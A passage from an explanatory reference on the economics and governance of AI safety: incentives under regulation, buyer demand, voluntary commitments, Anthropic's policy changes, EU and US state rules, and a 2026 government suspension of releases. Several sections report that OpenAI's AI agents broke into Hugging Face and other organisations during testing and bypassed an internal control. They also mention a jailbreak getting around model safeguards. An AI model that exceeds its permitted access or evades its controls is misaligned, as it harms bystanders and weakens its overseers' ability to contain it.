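| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Client must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Client must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, client 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If the law then requires the client to reach 0.38, the provider can stop spending on safety because it knows the client will make up the whole amount and still earn a small profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38, or by about a quarter, even though the product already met the minimum before the law required it. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in this example. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

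A high safety minimum for the client alone makes the product safe, but the provider takes all the profit. With minimums for both companies, safety doubles and each earns more than it did without a rule. A simple promise could not achieve this, because once the provider had raised safety to 0.5, the client would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. The law makes the promise binding, which gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

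Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how the two models treat competition, bargaining and the cost of safety. In Tsoy's model, clients already make up for a careless provider without any rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new reason to do less. In the older model, the client adds the same 0.25 no matter how little the provider has done, unless a law demands more. Tsoy's assumption suits mistakes that a travel agency can fix by training the model on its own data. If only the provider can fix a fault, regulating the client is a poor substitute for regulating the provider.

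### What buyers have paid for

The evidence that buyers pay for safety is thin. In the best example, the head of strategic technology partnerships at Salesforce, a business software company, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic also reported more revenue than OpenAI from selling developers access to its models, $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion.

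But Kahn attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance, above all in coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, adopted Claude for some office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Anthropic's executives reply that reliability and safety are almost the same thing, since customers want an AI that follows instructions and rarely makes things up. This is a fair point about everyday mistakes, but it makes it hard to tell how much customers value safety apart from the quality of the product.

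Surveys differ on whether buyers put security first. Quinn's *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY* reports that more than 1,500 companies ranked security above cost and performance when choosing technology and telecoms suppliers. When Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they choose AI suppliers, the top three answers were expertise in AI (52 percent), data handling and privacy (51 percent), and price (45 percent). Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* polled only 70 people, of whom 36 percent chose performance and accuracy and 23 percent chose privacy and security.

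These answers mostly concern protecting the buyer's own data. Buyers can also give them without acting on them, and their actions seem to follow capability more closely. Supply Chain Dive reports a survey in which nearly half of large business buyers had switched software providers to get better AI features. Suppliers do not seem to feel much pressure over safety either. In *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), a report for the research firm Gartner, heads of technology companies ranked AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee thinks they are missing an opportunity, because better safeguards would help them close sales faster.

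Customers' willingness to pay also has a limit. Nolan (2026) suggests that American AI companies may have reached it with their newest and most expensive models, and that customers are turning to open-source AI instead. A business that switches to a free model can still train it for safety, but it pays no fee that would repay further safety work on the original model.

In February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after it refused to loosen safeguards on military use of Claude. OpenAI took over a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). The next day, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), Claude became the most downloaded app in the US, and Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Anthropic's caution lost it one very large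 customer but won support from many small ones. However, those small customers were protesting against a military deal, and one day of deleted apps is weak evidence of lasting sales.

The second event was the July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported in August that the break-in was costing OpenAI millions. That is little next to what the company owes for compute. OpenAI might have grown faster without the break-in, but its third quarter was better than Anthropic's, so customers did not leave in large numbers.

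Buyers who want a safe product may also want it soon. Daniela Amodei told students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. She also described how uncomfortable it is to tell customers that they must wait for an AI model. Tsoy's model leaves out this delay, because safety training in it costs money but takes no time. It therefore cannot show whether customers' demand for safety would outweigh the advantage of reaching the market first.

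### Harm to people who are not customers

The travel agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice, because travellers complain or book elsewhere. These mistakes happen often enough for the agency to compare suppliers, and they are small enough for it to survive while it learns. Tsoy's model covers only errors of this kind, not catastrophes.

The July break-in harmed people who had no such influence. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days that the models they were testing had attacked it. As a bystander, Hugging Face had no fee to renegotiate or order to cancel. Its losses appear in neither a nor b in the cost formula above.

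Demand for new models may have contributed to the harm. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI later notified dozens of other organizations that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services.

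The gap between private and public losses would be much larger in a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $1.5 billion a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger, and its customers have little reason to pay the rest.

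Some safety work protects both customers and the public. Anthropic's filters, for example, make it harder to trick Claude into revealing a client's secrets or giving instructions for a biological weapon. Customers who pay for the first protection help fund the second, but they gain much less from secure testing of unreleased models or from slower research. A more reliable product can also sell so much better that total accidents rise. Tsoy includes this effect when counting harm to consumers.

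Buyers could use their purchases to protect outsiders. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman suggest that businesses and governments could buy only from AI companies that have passed checks by licensed independent organizations. They add that only a government can set a minimum that applies to every company, because voluntary standards bind only those that opt in. Governments could start with their own purchases, but in February the Pentagon used its buying power to demand weaker safeguards.

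## What companies have done under voluntary commitments

Customers mostly pay for protection against their own losses, so governments have asked AI companies to promise the public more protection. These voluntary commitments are public promises that no law enforces. A company can publish a safety policy at little cost, but delaying a profitable model can cost it billions, so a delay is much better evidence that a commitment led the company to do something it would not have done anyway.

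### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, pay outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated content. They also promised to publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

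*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

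| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average is 53 percent. (The study lists Adobe at 37 percent, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50.)

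Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. Companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, since they have a commercial reason to guard them and a security reason to keep their methods secret. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to report flaws, with an average of 34 percent. Companies have little reason to keep these payments secret, because a reward attracts reports only if outsiders know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

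All 16 companies described what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and such descriptions do also serve as advertising.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't be used to determine whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model, so a company could have met all of them while developing models as fast as it could.

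### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds and publish them in a safety framework. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

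Twelve companies published a frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, and the scores cover what companies wrote down rather than what they do.

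Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Without clearer definitions, outsiders cannot tell when the Seoul promise requires a company to stop. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

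The scores also bear on Amodei's main argument for voluntary action, which he calls a race to the top. In his second essay on pacing, he gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. The effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the industry, but he admits that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

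Safety frameworks seem to have spread from one company to another, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's. But most of the contents did not spread. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, by copying the best practice on each criterion from its peers. The gap is widest in governance, such as internal audits and risk officers, where the best practices would earn 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Setting up an audit department requires no new science, but companies may hesitate because an independent risk officer could delay or block a release.

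### Promises that depend on rivals

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models against what competitors do, and warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

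The reasoning behind such clauses can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose three companies each have a model that could help an attacker make the same weapon. Once two have released theirs, the third release adds almost no danger. If each company expects the other two to release, each can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but if all three held back, the attacker would get no help from these models.

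Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The commitment covered both developing and deploying models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

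This policy does seem to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it also calls the costs reasonable, so the promise had not yet required a large sacrifice. The company also had to start meeting a matching security standard that month, but in the same month it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk, which may be true.

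In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The announcement added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also acknowledged that no developer had yet had to pause while others moved ahead, so it withdrew the most demanding part of its promise before having to keep it.

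The new policy sets out when Anthropic will delay because of its rivals' actions. The last row of the table below is an inference from what the policy omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead |
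| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless rival is level or ahead | Nothing about delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach what appears to be this threshold, so the clauses could soon matter.

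The second row fits the trust dilemma from the start of this reference, in which each company does best by slowing if it believes the others will. But Anthropic wants strong evidence about every relevant rival, so one secretive company is enough to release it from the promise. If Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting such evidence about each of four rivals, its chance of getting it about all four would be only 41 percent.

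Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restore a little of what the company removed. The July 2026 version says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where no clause requires it. If an argument that other companies' models are riskier anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

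According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some conclude that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. In Anthropic's defence, Gan's model suggests that a company that slows down alone gives up nearly all its chance of leading the market and leaves most of the danger in place. A promise to slow down alone was probably never very credible, but Anthropic made it, and employees, customers and governments had reason to rely on it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which contains no exception for what rivals do.

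### The slowdown call of September 2026

Anthropic had already asked in early June, before Amodei's call in September, for a way to slow or suspend AI development, provided that the other leading companies took part and could prove it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidential papers to sell shares, in the same fortnight as they published their warnings. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, and said that Musk would never slow down.

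In late July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of automated AI research. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

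Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the July break-in had shown how badly a large group of agents could behave. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if companies used them for safety research.

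Under the plan's three steps, each company first gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step does not limit its speed. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the plan would not require any company to fall behind.

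*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly within hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators and did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

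On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

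1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

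The accord creates no legal requirements, penalties or limits on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf had asked whether anyone should let them do so, given that competition for customers and investors' money was driving the risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

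The accord partly asks for measures the companies already had. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading companies already used internal controls, and that the model behind the July break-in had bypassed one of OpenAI's. An outside auditor might find such a weakness earlier, but the auditor reports to the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish evidence of how they keep their promises, which rivals would also need before trusting each other to slow down. In Gan's model, even good audits would reduce the danger only modestly, because safer companies would move faster.

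The companies did not appear to slow down much after the signing. That same day, OpenAI presented new products designed to let AI work longer and more independently, including a personal assistant. Altman had said OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November. By then it had begun to keep the only promise Amodei made without conditions, which was to work with embedded evaluators.

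New products are weak evidence about the pace of research, because a company can build them on models it finished months earlier. Research could have slowed in September without customers noticing. The accord contains no measure of progress that outsiders could use to check whether it did.

### When companies held back

The clearest recent case of a company withholding a product is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at hacking, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

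That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, Mythos. The financial cost is hard to estimate. Customers could still buy the company's older models, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter, though it might have grown even faster with Mythos on the market.

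Commercial motives could also explain part of the decision. A large model uses a lot of compute, and by the third quarter Anthropic was so short of it that it paid extra for short-term capacity. Serving a few organisations would have been much easier than serving everyone. A restricted release also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on Mythos's answers. The organisations that received the model were potential customers, and news of an AI too dangerous to release is good publicity. Scientific American described some researchers as wary of a pattern in Anthropic's announcements, and critics have said the company overstates what its systems can do.

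Anthropic also had legal reasons for caution. If criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital a week after its release, the victims' lawyers could have quoted Anthropic's own tests to show that the company knew the danger. Anthropic may also have been concerned for the public, but legal risk would give even a company without that concern a reason to be cautious.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction. The policy adopted in February sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking. Anthropic imposed the restriction two months after withdrawing its general promise to pause. Managers' judgement, and perhaps their fear of being blamed, seem to have mattered more than the written commitment.

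The restriction also slowed releases but may not have slowed research. Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally, including to help build its next model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a gap between building and releasing makes it harder for both firms to hold back.

Anthropic also lost business when it refused to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon. The contract that OpenAI took over was worth at most about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude and had little to do with the speed of development.

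OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in is the best example of restraint in research itself. It probably delayed later models, which companies in a race have most reason to avoid. But according to Altman the breach forced the pause, and Axios reports that he called it the first he had experienced "viscerally". A company whose agents have just attacked other businesses has practical and legal reasons to stop until it knows what went wrong, even if it never promised to.

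## What companies have done under binding rules

A company that breaks a promise may lose some of its reputation, but one that breaks a law can also lose money or access to a market. Companies can respond to a law by complying, redesigning the product, withholding it where the law applies, moving their business, lobbying for a different law, or leaving the market. AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured these responses well. The best measurements concern an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018.

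### Apps and investors after the GDPR

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They then modelled how people choose apps and when developers find it worthwhile to make one. In the model, the GDPR lowers both app use and consumer surplus (the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third in the long run.

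Most of the missing apps would probably have failed, but developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, 100,000 new apps produce about 100 hits and 50,000 produce about 50. Users can therefore lose a lot when developers release fewer new apps, even if they would never have opened most of the missing ones.

University of Oxford researchers (2022) think the study probably overestimates the number of apps that left, because it has no control group of similar apps that the law did not affect. If Google had removed abandoned apps from its store that spring, for example, the study would have counted those removals as an effect of the law.

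Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young EU technology companies with investment in similar companies in the US and the rest of the world, before and after GDPR took effect. For example, if European deals fell by 10 percent while deals elsewhere rose by 5 percent, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of about 15 percentage points. The data came from two commercial databases and, according to INFORMS, which published the final version, started more than two years before the EU adopted the law.

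The estimated effect varies between versions of the analysis. A press release on PR Newswire reported 26.1 percent fewer EU deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal. Together, those figures would mean that European companies raised about half as much as they otherwise would have. When the study appeared in a journal, AdExchanger reported a 36 percent relative fall in investment. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found the largest effects among newer companies, those that worked with data and those that sold to consumers. Effects were much smaller between 2016 and 2018, so investors seem to have reacted more to the law's application than to its adoption.

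Data Catalyst, the organisation behind the press release, had also supported Wagman's work, and it presented the results as a lesson for US privacy legislation. The study later passed peer review. Measuring the fall in European deals relative to US deals can still exaggerate the total loss. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two regions grows by two deals, but the worldwide total stays the same. Some investors may have done this. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that after the GDPR, US investors less often led a group investing in a European company or funded a European company alone.

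Neither the app study nor the investment study put a value on privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* says the law made European apps less intrusive. People may value this without using any app more, and they may never notice that they avoided a data theft because a company had stopped collecting their data. Some of the lost investment would have gone to companies whose profits depended on using data without permission, which the law was meant to prevent.

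These results are a poor guide to what a frontier AI company would do. An app that earns a few hundred euros a year doesn't justify a lawyer's fee, but a company with billions in European sales has good reason to pay for compliance. The results are more relevant to small companies that build products on top of frontier models.

### Signing and refusing the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, since August 2025. Companies that offer these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

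Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice drawn up by independent experts. The code is voluntary, but signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reviewed it in 2025, and the Commission's later list includes none of the best-known Chinese developers.

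xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". The chapters it rejected cover transparency and copyright, so it seems to have objected more to rules about training material than to rules about catastrophic risk. Neither xAI nor Meta escaped the law by refusing. They must prove in some other way that they obey it, which probably costs more and gives them less certainty.

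Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the code shortly before enforcement began. This counts as compliance, but it is weak evidence that the law changed anything, because a company that can comply by describing its existing practices has not had to change much.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so an AI company could not avoid them by moving abroad unless it also gave up its European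 customers.

The Commission started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which researchers and campaign groups warned that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The letter asked the EU to learn how to verify those claims, for example on compute use and test results. Critics had already complained in October about the slow pace and thin resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

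The EU also postponed part of the law. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original date. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the delay gave them much of what they wanted. It also rewarded companies that had put off preparing over those that had already spent money on it, so companies may wait longer to prepare for the next deadline.

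### Products withheld from Europe

AI companies sometimes release a model in the US before they release it in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

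The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. The report tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is only mildly reassuring, because the act's duties for these models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

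The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK had fewer delays. GovAI's report suggests that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. If so, a clearer law could reduce delays without being weaker.

Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model. The only such delay in the EU was 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, and developers there could use the model immediately through Anthropic's API. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies held back no publicly released model from the EU or the UK. Delays have become less common as the companies have grown more commercial, which suggests European sales are worth more to them than compliance costs.

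Outsiders often cannot verify why a company withheld a product. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for keeping its new assistant off European iPhones. Apple said that regulators would have forced it to give rival assistants deep access to users' devices, and that they had rejected its plan to phase in a safer form of access over 18 months. The European Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute*. Apple still planned to offer the assistant on European Macs, so it was responding to a specific rule for phones and tablets rather than leaving the market.

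Withholding a product can also be a form of lobbying, because customers who miss a feature may blame their politicians. Markeviciute (2026) thinks Apple's announcement turned a debate among Brussels insiders into a consumer issue. But a company can use this tactic only if it can do without the sales for a while, and Apple earns most of its European income from the phones themselves.

A regional delay does little for safety, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can still attack a computer in Paris.

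### State laws with small fines

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

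New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

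For the smallest company that these duties cover in California and New York, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. An EU fine of 3 percent would be 15 times as much. The gap grows with revenue because the state fines are fixed. The model in the earlier example of a delayed release would earn $30 billion a year, or $1 million about every 18 minutes, so a company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine than delay the release by a day. Even an EU fine of $2 billion would equal only about 25 days of that model's revenue.

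The fines matter less if the duties are easy to meet, and so far they mostly are. The leading companies had published safety frameworks before California required them. But a large company can now break the law by violating its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the model lacked safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods.

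The dispute shows a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own policy, since the company chooses the wording. The company can also change the policy. California requires a company to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but not to keep the old standard. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its unconditional promise to pause. Annual audits in Illinois may make a framework harder to ignore, but they would not stop a company from writing a weak one.

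### When the US government stopped a release

No federal law required companies to submit their models for approval. Anthropic and OpenAI had let a Commerce Department centre test models before release since 2024, and other leading companies agreed to do the same in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that proposed a more formal version of this arrangement (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

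The order calls this framework voluntary and says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. It was milder than an earlier draft, which Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market by other means.

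| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
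| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad release |

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so complying meant suspending access for everyone. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was complying.

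By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the order was thin. The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique uncovered minor software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Outsiders cannot check the government's side because its letter contained no details.

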